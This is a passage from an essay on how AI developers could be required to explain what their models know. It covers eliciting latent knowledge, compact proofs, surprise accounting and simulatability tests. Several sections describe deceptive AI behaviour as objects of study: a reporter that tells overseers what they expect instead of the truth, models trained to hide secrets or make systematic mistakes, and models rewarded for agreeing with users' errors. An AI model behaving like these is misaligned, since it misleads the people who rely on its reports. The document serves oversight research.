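These arguments require us to recognise when a predictor "knows" that an answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge. They don't need one, because nobody would seriously doubt that the predictor knows in their counterexamples. But a disclosure rule would need some definition, or a developer could always dispute what its system knew.

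Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* attempts to define **ascription universality**. Roughly, a question-answerer has this property if it is better informed than any computation it has to report on. To make this precise, we have to say what a computation believes. We take the question-answerer's answers as its beliefs. For any other computation *C*, Christiano allows every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs. We could put questions to *C* in some encoding. If *C* plays chess, we could assume that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense. We could also look at how its output depends on the facts. If *C* outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, we can say that *C* knows it is prime. These methods may ascribe different beliefs to *C*, and the question-answerer has to be better informed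 than *C* under all of them.

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything. Somebody who learns that the sky is clouding over should raise their estimate of the chance of rain, and on some days it will stay dry. Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a third party. Let E stand for the third party's expectations, and E₁ and E₂ for those of the two believers. Then E₁ **dominates** E₂ if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

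E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Whatever the third party learns about the two sets of beliefs, their estimate of *X* equals what they expect E₁'s estimate to be, so they never have a reason to correct E₁ by looking at E₂.

In the vault, let *X* be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it isn't. E₁ contains the beliefs the reporter states, and E₂ the beliefs we ascribe to the predictor. Suppose we learn that the reporter puts the chance that the diamond is there at about 0.9, while the predictor's state implies a chance of about 0.1. If the reporter is a human simulator and we think the predictor is good, we will believe the predictor. The left side of the equation is then about 0.1 and the right side about 0.9, so the reporter doesn't dominate the predictor. A random-seed reporter fails in the same way. With a perfect direct translator, we would never find this kind of disagreement.

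No single answerer can dominate every possible computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore considers a family of answerers, A[*C*], one for each computation *C*, and calls it universal if A[*C*] dominates *C* for every *C*. In the idealised version, A[*C*] depends only on how complex *C* is, while in the practical version it can also use *C* itself as a hint. For example, two AI systems could debate the answer in front of a human judge, while sharing weights and activations with the network in question throughout its training. Christiano didn't think any of the practical designs would be universal without further ideas.

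Christiano acknowledges that the definition leaves several things informal. The most important is what counts as a reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. Christiano's guideline is that the method shouldn't do the hard work itself. A commenter in Filan's thread had a similar worry about definitions so loose that rocks "know" the laws of physics. With a complicated enough decoder, somebody could read chess advice off the positions of the atoms in a rock, but the knowledge of chess would be in the decoder. It is less clear whether a program that simulates a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom, has beliefs about Alice. Somebody would have to find the link between atoms and people before reading off any such beliefs, and Christiano does not say exactly how much of this work is too much.

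"Nice" is also only roughly defined, as something like simple to state and not dependent on infinitely precise information. Whether an answerer dominates a model also depends on who the third party is. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of engineers at Google who believe their system serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. A developer could be satisfied that its answerer dominates its model while a regulator isn't, and the definition wouldn't show either to be mistaken, so a legal rule would have to specify whose expectations count.

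### Knowing what to ask

Even perfect answers are of limited use to somebody who doesn't know what to ask. Another of Filan's commenters, adamShimi, made this point and suggested that a Go professional would mainly contribute a sense of where to look. Before researchers discovered KataGo's trouble with looped groups, an ordinary player had little reason to ask about them. Asking might not have helped either, because a direct translator reports what the network represents, and KataGo often represents these groups incorrectly.

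Christiano and colleagues reply that safety may require only **narrow elicitation**, meaning truthful answers to straightforward questions people already understand. The owner of a diamond knows to ask whether it is still there. If the answer is "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. They can also ask why the room will look normal. An honest reporter doesn't have to explain an exotic method of theft, but it mustn't say the room will look normal because nothing has happened.

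This reply is convincing if a rule is meant to prevent disasters, but it gives up too much if the rule is meant to share knowledge, as one of their own examples shows. They imagine an AI that knows flu comes from viruses, and people who think it comes from miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and somebody asks the AI whether there was miasma. The AI should probably say yes, since these people use "miasma" to mean whatever makes guests at the same party fall ill together. Narrow elicitation doesn't require it to mention viruses, so the people get an answer as truthful as their question allows but are no closer to understanding flu.

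Universality requires somewhat more. People who can't formulate a question about viruses can still ask about things that depend on viruses, such as whether washing their hands would keep more guests healthy at the next party. An answerer that dominates the AI's beliefs has to use what the AI knows about viruses to answer this. People would then get some of the knowledge indirectly, as a collection of advice, but would have to come up with the theory themselves.

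### Finding an interpretation that fits

Direct translation can also go wrong, because the translator has to link words to parts of the predictor's state, and its only evidence for the links is the answers that people gave in training. A large state allows so many links that some will fit these answers by accident. The reporter's answers can then be "true" under an interpretation that has nothing to do with diamonds.

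Suppose the developers have 20 yes-or-no answers about whether the diamond is in the room. An unrelated feature of the state that is on half the time has a 1/2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching all 20. If a billion such features are available to the reporter, about 950 will match. We could interpret "the diamond is in the room" as meaning that any one of these features is on, and all 20 answers would be true. But in the next case, about half of the 950 features will be on, whether or not the diamond is in the room.

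One reply is to ask more questions, which removes features that match the answers by accident. With 40 answers, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.001. A preference for simple links also helps, because it rules out decoders that contain all the answers themselves. But more questions of the same kind don't remove the human simulator, because the feature "a person watching would think that the diamond is in the room" matches every answer that people are sure of.

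The developers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from people's answers about the vault. They could train the reporter on the judgements of researchers who have worked out what particular parts of the network do, so that its interpretation has to fit how the network is built. This would help only as far as those judgements are reliable. They could also experiment in cases where the researchers know the truth but keep it out of the reporter's training.

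### Experiments in which the researchers know the answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) describe an early experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the models marked a sum as correct when the name was Bob if its first digit was one too high, as in 60 + 25 = 95.

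The researchers then trained simple probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on prompts with Bob. The models output the right answer when the prompt contains Alice, so a probe could have learned to track either the truth or the model's output. This is similar to the choice between the two reporters in the vault.

The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Mallen and colleagues expressed the result as a share of the gap between a low and a high benchmark:

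(probe's score − low) / (high − low).

The low benchmark was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the high benchmark was a probe trained on the truth with Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained on easy questions with Alice and tested on hard ones with Bob, it recovered 75%. The benchmarks averaged 0.53 and 0.87 in this harder test, so 75% corresponds to a score of about 0.79.

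The models' activations therefore often tracked the truth when their answers didn't. But on science questions the same method recovered only 40% of the gap in the harder test, and one method that learned from unlabelled prompts recovered 15% on average across the tasks. The experiment was probably easier than the vault. Each model still had to compute the right answers for Alice, which made it more likely to keep representing them, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules.

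More recent experiments use models that keep secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that give hints about a word, such as "gold", but refuse to reveal it. The word never appears in their training data or prompts, so the models have to infer it. Because the researchers know the word, they can score any method of eliciting it.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models whose developers had trained them to suppress sensitive topics. In one model, training for honesty on other subjects raised the share of hidden facts uncovered by questioning from 26% to 73%. The training included nothing about the sensitive topics, so the facts must have come from what the model already knew. But giving a model the start of a text to continue also worked well, which may mean that the censorship was weak. In *Towards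 Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that success with models whose knowledge is easy to elicit is weak evidence for a method.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the vault case because its training rewards a model for telling people what they already believe. The model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and judges whether the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for accepting it. The researchers varied *s* between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with a mistake sometimes earned more points than pointing it out. Each prompt included a label showing how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, indicating a strict evaluator that the model had never encountered.

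Training with labels reduced the share of wrong answers that models accepted from 47.9% to 21.6%. Shuffled labels made almost no difference (47.6%), so the models must have used what the labels meant. But the method worked in only six of nine training runs. In the other three, the models still agreed with users too readily.

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal, in which developers label each answer with how careful the evaluator was, then ask for the answers of a more careful evaluator than any in the data. It worried that a model would learn how the real answers came about, and behave badly when given a label that no real evaluator could have produced. The six successful runs show that this failure isn't inevitable with small sums, but we can't infer from them how a model would interpret "a perfectly careful evaluator" for a question that no person can check.

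Giving the reporter better access to the model doesn't solve this problem. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter inside the model, as a second persona that can draw on the model's internal states. But the human simulator in the vault example also had access to all of the predictor's states.

An inspector could use the method of these experiments and hold back some questions whose answers they know, to use as a test. A developer who had handed over only weights would fail at once, because nothing would answer the questions. To catch a human simulator or a random-seed reporter, the inspector would need questions on which they know more than the people the reporter imitates. They could create some by staging thefts in the vault themselves, but this wouldn't work for the kinds of theft that only the predictor understands.

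## The view that an explanation must be shorter than the computation it explains

On another view, an inspector can judge an explanation by how much work it saves, whereas testing a system with questions requires knowing some of the answers beforehand. Peter Leko could remember his method for winning with a queen against a rook, while the endgame table had 1.9 million entries. A trace of a network's computation doesn't meet this standard, because reading it takes as many steps as the network took.

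The main argument for this view is that people understand things by finding regularities, which allow shorter descriptions. Somebody who knows the rule for leap years doesn't need a list of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to their paper on the philosophy of interpretability, also links compression to understanding and sets out what else a good explanation needs.

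### How a full trace scores

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted a principled way to choose between rival explanations. Two research groups had published plausible but contradictory accounts of how a small network performs the same mathematical task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected a list of "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science and applied it to the trace.

| Virtue | What a good explanation does | The trace |
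|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | Follows the causes step by step | Passes |
| Accuracy, descriptiveness | Fits the observations, together and one by one | Passes |
| Precision, power | Makes narrow predictions | Passes |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that a test could refute | Passes |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions | Passes |
| Co-explanation, unification | Connects different observations | Fails |
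| Priors | Draws on background knowledge | Doesn't use any |
| Simplicity | Compresses what it explains | Fails |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts something new | Fails |
| Being hard to vary | Stops working if somebody changes the details | Fails |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general laws | Fails |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define most of these mathematically. For example, let P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) be the probability that an explanation *E* gives to *n* observations together. Its co-explanation is

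log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ],

which is zero if *E* treats the observations as unrelated. In a pile of traces nothing connects one input with another, so the pile scores zero.

The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and an explanation with different details would predict the wrong seasons in Australia. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. A trace doesn't meet this condition, because replacing a weight of 0.3172 with 0.3171 usually makes no noticeable difference to what the network does.

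Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues of an explanation, and the trace lacks all three. They still call it a valid explanation, since it describes real causes inside the network and makes testable predictions. A developer could therefore satisfy a rule that required only a valid explanation by handing over the trace.

Whether a trace counts as a simple explanation depends on how we measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider counting the things an explanation mentions, counting the bits needed to write it down, and finding the length of the shortest program that would print it. Traces do surprisingly well on the last measure. A program that prints the traces of a million inputs needs little more than the weights, the inputs and an instruction to run the network, so the traces come out about as simple as the weights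 file. A test that rejects traces has to measure the work of getting through an explanation as well as the space it takes up.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to count this work. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network started from a different random point, and on average they got 99.92% of inputs right.

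For each network, the researchers wanted to prove that it gets at least a fraction *b* of all inputs right. Each proof combines a calculation that produces *b* from the weights with a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the network's accuracy, whatever its weights are. The argument is short, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

Two of the possible proofs require no understanding of the network. The brute-force proof runs it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The trivial proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be lower than 0%. Between these, as Gross explained in Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), running the network on half the inputs can prove a lower bound of about 50%,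 so without understanding, the bound grows only in proportion to the work. An explanation is useful if it allows a better bound for the same work.

The researchers did find out how their networks operate. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each input item contributes to the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network then copies the number that gets the most. For the list 10, 50, 20, 30, nearly all the attention goes to 50.

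One of the shorter proofs uses only part of this account. Gross and colleagues showed that if a network of this type is right on certain simpler lists, it must be right on mixtures of them. For [10, 50, 20, 30], the simpler lists keep the 50 and the final 30 but contain at most one other number, such as [10, 50, 10, 30] or [20, 50, 20, 30]. There are far fewer of these lists, so the proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

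Proofs that used the whole account needed as few as 2²¹ operations, but the best of these proved a bound of only 70.2%. Leaving out one mathematical trick cut this to 34.9%, and some other short proofs established almost nothing. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and checked the approach on another 604 networks, which read lists of various lengths. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the researchers' account more closely. The test therefore penalises a short but wrong account, which measuring length alone would not do.

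The short proofs lost so much accuracy because a prover has to allow for the worst case. Suppose an account of a network leaves out 10,000 tiny effects, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically total around 1. A prover who can't show that they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof became useless.

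Later work applied the method to networks that do clock arithmetic and related operations. In the interview with Filan, Gross said the techniques for bounding leftover errors had carried over unchanged. But Gross expected the bounds for a small language model to be worthless unless the explanation had almost as many parts as there were examples. The plan for that model was to use the incomplete proof to find where the explanation was weakest. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

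### What has to get shorter

Gross told Filan that these proofs compress the trace of running the network on every input, not the network itself. This distinction affects whether a weights file can count as an explanation.

The network that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 weights. A table of its answers would have nearly 17 million entries, about 2,000 times as many, so a developer could present the weights as a short explanation of what the network does. An inspector could object that the weights file is as long as the weights, so the developer has compressed nothing. Comparing the file's length with that of the table or the weights doesn't show how much work the file saves.

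If the comparison is with the trace over all inputs, the weights alone don't explain how often the network is right. A recipient who has only the weights must still run the network on every input, which takes 2⁴⁷ operations, or settle for a sample. An account that reduces the work to 2²⁵ operations is an explanation, even if it takes up more space than the weights.

An explanation can be larger than the system it explains. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an example from the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules fit into about 200 bits, but a regularity in how the grid develops may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, and any explanation of the regularity has to describe that pattern. Gross makes a similar point about a tool for breaking down a network's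 activations into simpler features. The tool has more features than the network has dimensions, but only a few are active on any input, so there is less to work through.

This measure ignores how long it takes to find an explanation. Gross's proofs are quick to check, but finding them took people a lot of study. Ignoring that effort seems right for a disclosure rule, because the developer searches once and every recipient benefits. However, the inspector has to decide in advance which behaviour needs explaining. A developer could give a very short proof that a chess program never makes an illegal move, without explaining how the program chooses among the legal ones.

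### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs but concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. Proving that something has no pattern is often very hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though a tenth is the obvious estimate unless somebody finds a pattern. The Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* therefore proposes **heuristic explanations**, which treat things as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. The Center produced one for the network that finds the largest number. The explanation's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds, but had no guarantee.

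To score such explanations, the Center uses **surprise accounting**. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a coin that lands heads ten times in a row is worth 10 bits. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

and lower is better. The explanation is charged for every check that happened to come out right for no apparent reason. This plays the part of a proof's length, while the remaining surprise plays the part of its looseness, but both are now in the same unit.

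The Center's example is a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed into both a top half and a bottom half. Each half combines the inputs in pairs through seven AND or OR gates until one value is left, with NOT gates scattered throughout. A final gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every input, and we want to know why.

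There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is, as far as we know, equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the chance that all of them are TRUE is 1/2²⁵⁶. The remaining surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR but could have been an AND, so stating which it is takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both its inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time if they are random. Each output now has a 0.75 chance of being TRUE, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

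The NOT gates follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the first eight pairs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, including the two connections into the final gate, either both have one or neither does. Checking all 15 pairs takes 15 bits, which brings the explanation's total to 16.

The two halves therefore start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. If an AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other, their outputs stay opposite, but if the two gates are the same kind, the correlation is roughly lost. We haven't yet noticed any pattern in these gates, so we assume that each case is equally likely, and the correlation halves at each of the three layers, to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125. The chance that both inputs to the final gate are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125)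 = 0.21875. Each output is now TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking this for seven pairs adds another 7 bits. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

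| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly improves the score by itself, because it uses 15 bits and saves slightly more than 15. It helps much only once somebody notices the other gates. Someone who judged each piece of an explanation separately could easily reject a piece that the full explanation needs.

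A developer who handed over the circuit diagram without comment would score 256, the worst result in the table. The diagram is complete and correct, and the recipient could use it to check all 256 inputs, but it doesn't make the result less surprising. Surprise accounting therefore rules out a bare transfer as an explanation without a special rule about weights files.

Researchers can also use the score to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. Somebody built this circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding a copy rewritten so that it always outputs the opposite, and joining the halves with an OR. To get the opposite output, they swapped the AND and OR gates in the copy and changed the NOT gates only where the eight inputs enter. Unless the random choice produced another pattern by chance, there is none left to find. More generally, the Center suggests comparing an explanation's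 total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also in bits. If the two amounts match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Some of the numbers rest on judgement. The final OR gate adds only 1 bit if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and somebody has to decide which features of a large network are coincidences that count towards the total. Two honest inspectors could reach different totals, although they would probably agree that 23 is much better than 256.

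### Knowledge that may not compress

Some of what a system knows may have no shorter description. A language model that has memorised telephone numbers can't derive them from a rule. If the numbers are random and seven digits long, each takes about 23.3 bits, and a list of a thousand takes about 23,300, however it is encoded. The commenter on Filan's Go challenge who imagined 20,000 arbitrary coefficients had a similar worry. If explanations must compress, a developer could seemingly never explain knowledge of this kind.

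Surprise accounting can handle this because it compares explanations with each other and sets no fixed limit on their length. According to the Center, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. But a table of the weekday of every date in a century is a bad explanation, because it takes about 103,000 bits and the rules of the calendar take far fewer. A developer who gave us that table would be leaving out the pattern, which isn't a problem for the developer with the telephone numbers because they have no pattern.

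A lookup table also differs from a weights file that contains the same facts. Each number in the table has a name next to it, and a recipient can find any entry without running the network.

The 20,000 coefficients are less of a problem than they seem, because even a list that we can't shorten may let us work out what a program does with less computation than running it. Suppose a Go program evaluates a position by adding up 20,000 features of the board, each multiplied by its own coefficient. If we know the average value of each feature over a million positions, we can multiply each average by its coefficient and add up the results to get the program's average evaluation. This takes 20,000 multiplications, and we don't have to run the program on any position.

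This shortcut doesn't work for the weights of a deep network. The network applies functions such as max(0, *z*) between its layers, and the average of max(0, *z*) depends on more than the average of *z*. If *z* is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, its average is 0, but the average of max(0, *z*) is 0.5. A developer who calls a deep network's weights just a long list of coefficients is therefore claiming too much.

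Gross replies more generally that a network that handles inputs it has never seen must treat them like inputs it has seen, so its computations on different inputs have something in common that an explanation can use. In the interview with Filan, Gross gives the example of synonyms, which a language model should process in much the same way. The argument shows that some compression is possible wherever a network generalises, but not how much, and it doesn't apply to facts the network has only memorised.

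A developer can always claim that no shorter explanation exists, and there is no general method for proving such a claim, even when it is true. A shorter explanation can also take time to find. Leko, for example, found his method only after a night's thought. It would be reasonable to accept a table only after a serious search for a better explanation, and to stop accepting it if somebody later finds one.

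### Explaining networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Center's *AlgZoo* shows how far researchers are from meeting this standard. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Center defines full understanding as an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The largest network its researchers think they more or less understand in this sense has 32 weights. They tried hard to understand one with 432 weights and failed.

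The smallest network they describe has ten weights and reads only two numbers, so it has to say which is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where the coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. The researchers charged their explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size
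- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the other two regions, where the coefficients match to within about one part in 2¹¹

Almost no surprise remains, because the tiny mismatch in the last two regions accounts for the errors. The total is about 40 bits, which the Center thinks is plausibly the amount of optimisation that training supplied.

This approach checks every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps a network takes. For the 32-weight network, which reads three numbers, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Checking regions was hopeless for the 432-weight network, which reads ten numbers and gets 95.3% of lists right. So they looked for meaningful parts, and found that five of its sixteen neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving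 out one of the entries. If we know the largest number with each entry left out in turn, we can find the second-largest.

The researchers extended this idea into a hand-designed network that gets 99% of lists right. So they learned a good method for the task from a network that they couldn't fully explain. They don't know what most of the other eleven neurons do, and they couldn't use what they had found to estimate the trained network's accuracy efficiently. The hand-designed network may be more useful to share under a rule about sharing knowledge of the subject, but it isn't enough for a rule about what the trained network will do, because it doesn't account for that network's mistakes.

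Language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, and they have billions or trillions of weights. Developers therefore could not currently comply with a law that required full understanding in the Center's sense. A weaker rule could require them to report their best score for comparison with the score of the bare weights.

### Explanations that nobody can read

The view also faces an objection from its own supporters. The explanations the Center is looking for, as described in its *Competing with sampling* (2025), would be written in a formal language and could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would read them to estimate, for example, how often the network would do something catastrophic. On this account, a developer could explain a system perfectly even if no human recipient learned anything from the file.

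The Center's reason is that people would otherwise have to run the system many times, which is unlikely to reveal rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it just by running the system would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's chance separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million runs.

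The **matching sampling principle** is the Center's conjecture that a suitable explanation always lets an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling. Let *M* be the network with weights θ, and π the explanation, which may be about as long as θ. The average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The algorithm *G* gets the same computing time and has to match this:

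E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

Here *c* and *x* are two parts of the input, and *G* estimates the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. The Center's first version had no *c*, so the explanation could simply contain the right answer. With a random *c*, there are generally too many answers to list. An inspector could likewise choose the questions only after developers have submitted their explanation.

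*G* must also be mechanistic, a term the Center doesn't define formally. Roughly, *G* has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without treating a few examples as typical. If the structure gives no reason to predict anything but 0, and the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs that *G* checks, the estimate should count those hundred as 1 and the rest as 0.

An unreadable explanation that passed this test would be much more useful than a weights file, because people could use it to get reliable answers to questions that the weights alone don't let them answer in a reasonable time. But those answers would be numbers. People might learn that the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ without knowing which three conditions it depends on. The Center says that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. A rule meant to give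 people knowledge has to specify people as the recipients and include a test of what they have learned, because the amount of compression doesn't measure that.

The Center has since beaten sampling for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in a layer feeds into every unit in the next. The method computes a statistical description of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. For instance, if *z* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of max(0, *z*) can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, whereas an average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. After several layers the activations are no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks the most important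 deviations.

The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. But these networks had random, untrained weights, so they contained no knowledge to explain. The method also degrades more with depth than sampling does. The Center and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to do better on deeper random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and a compute budget equal to roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

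In trained networks, the current method may ignore the deviations that matter. The Center suspects that the algorithm will need advice about which deviations to follow, and that developers could update this advice throughout training. The advice could describe a simpler random process that could have produced the trained weights, which would make it a compressed version of the weights. The Center doubts that this will work exactly as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights in a way that is easy to do and hard to undo. A short description of the original weights would then do little to help predict what the network does with the scrambled ones.

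## The view that an explanation must let its recipient do something new

On this view, somebody has explained what a system knows when a particular recipient can afterwards do something, without the system, that they couldn't do before. Peter Leko would have met this standard at breakfast, because he could win with his own method against any defence from the endgame table. A file that only an algorithm can read may give people accurate numbers without teaching them anything. If explaining is a kind of teaching, such a file doesn't explain anything to them.

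The main argument for this view is that people already check understanding by looking at what someone can do. A driving examiner watches the learner drive and doesn't need to read the instructor's notes. Likewise, an inspector who tests recipients doesn't have to decide whether a good explanation consists of sentences, diagrams or practice problems. Patent law applies a similar test, under which a person skilled in the field must be able to carry out the invention from the application.

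### Measuring what a recipient has learned

Researchers most often test how well a recipient can predict a system's behaviour on new inputs after receiving an explanation. They call this **simulatability**. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the recipient sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the recipient sees an input, the system's output and an explanation, and predicts how the system would respond to a changed input.

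A high score alone proves little. If a bank's system refuses 80% of loan applications, anyone who always answers "refused" will be right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore subtract what the recipient could do anyway:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide by the room for improvement:

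normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points and the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A negative gain means the recipient would have done better without the explanation.

These formulas measure what people have learned about the system. A rule about sharing knowledge of a subject could use the same subtraction with another task, such as solving chess problems or diagnosing patients.

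### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can pass a forward-simulation test just by giving away the output. "The system refused this application because it refuses applications like this one" lets anybody predict the output but explains nothing. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They used a model as the recipient and checked whether it could predict the output from the explanation alone. They then measured how much the explanations improved prediction, separately for those that gave the answer away and those that didn't, and averaged the two results with equal weight.

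For example, suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations give away the answer and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 10 leave it at 60%. The ordinary gain is 36 points, and the adjusted gain is (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points. The adjustment is a compromise, because all 20 points still come from explanations that give the answer away. But Hase and colleagues didn't think that such explanations were necessarily bad. A doctor explaining a diagnosis, for instance, will normally say what it is.

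In *Evaluating Explanations: How much do explanations from the teacher aid students?*, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) trained a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student received the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test, so they could help only if it learned something from them that applied to new cases. Explanations written by people helped. The most useful automatic method was attention, which shows how much weight the teacher gave to each word.

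### Which tools the recipient may use

Testing what someone has learned from an explanation requires taking away the system as well as the explanation. In an invented example, three people predict the decisions of a bank's loan system, and each initially gets 60 out of 100 right. One then receives the system's weights, with nothing to run them on. Another has an hour's lesson and learns that the system refuses applicants whose repayments would exceed a third of their income, unless they have had the same job for ten years. The third receives the weights and a computer that can run them.

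| What the recipient gets | Right before | Right after | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 60 | 60 | 0 points | 0% |
| A lesson | 60 | 85 | 25 points | 62.5% |
| The weights and a computer | 60 | 100 | 40 points | 100% |

The person with the computer gets the best score despite having learned nothing about the bank's decisions. Filan's commenters found the same loophole in the Go challenge. If the test forbids running the system, this person's score returns to 60 and the lesson produces the best score.

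It seems enough to exclude the system, copies of it and anybody who can consult it. Forbidding all computers would be too strict, since people use calculators and spreadsheets for work that requires understanding. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a similar restriction in *Would this change your answer?*. They asked one model to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The predictor could use tools that read the other model's activations, but it couldn't change the prompt or the activations and watch the result. Doing so would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict.

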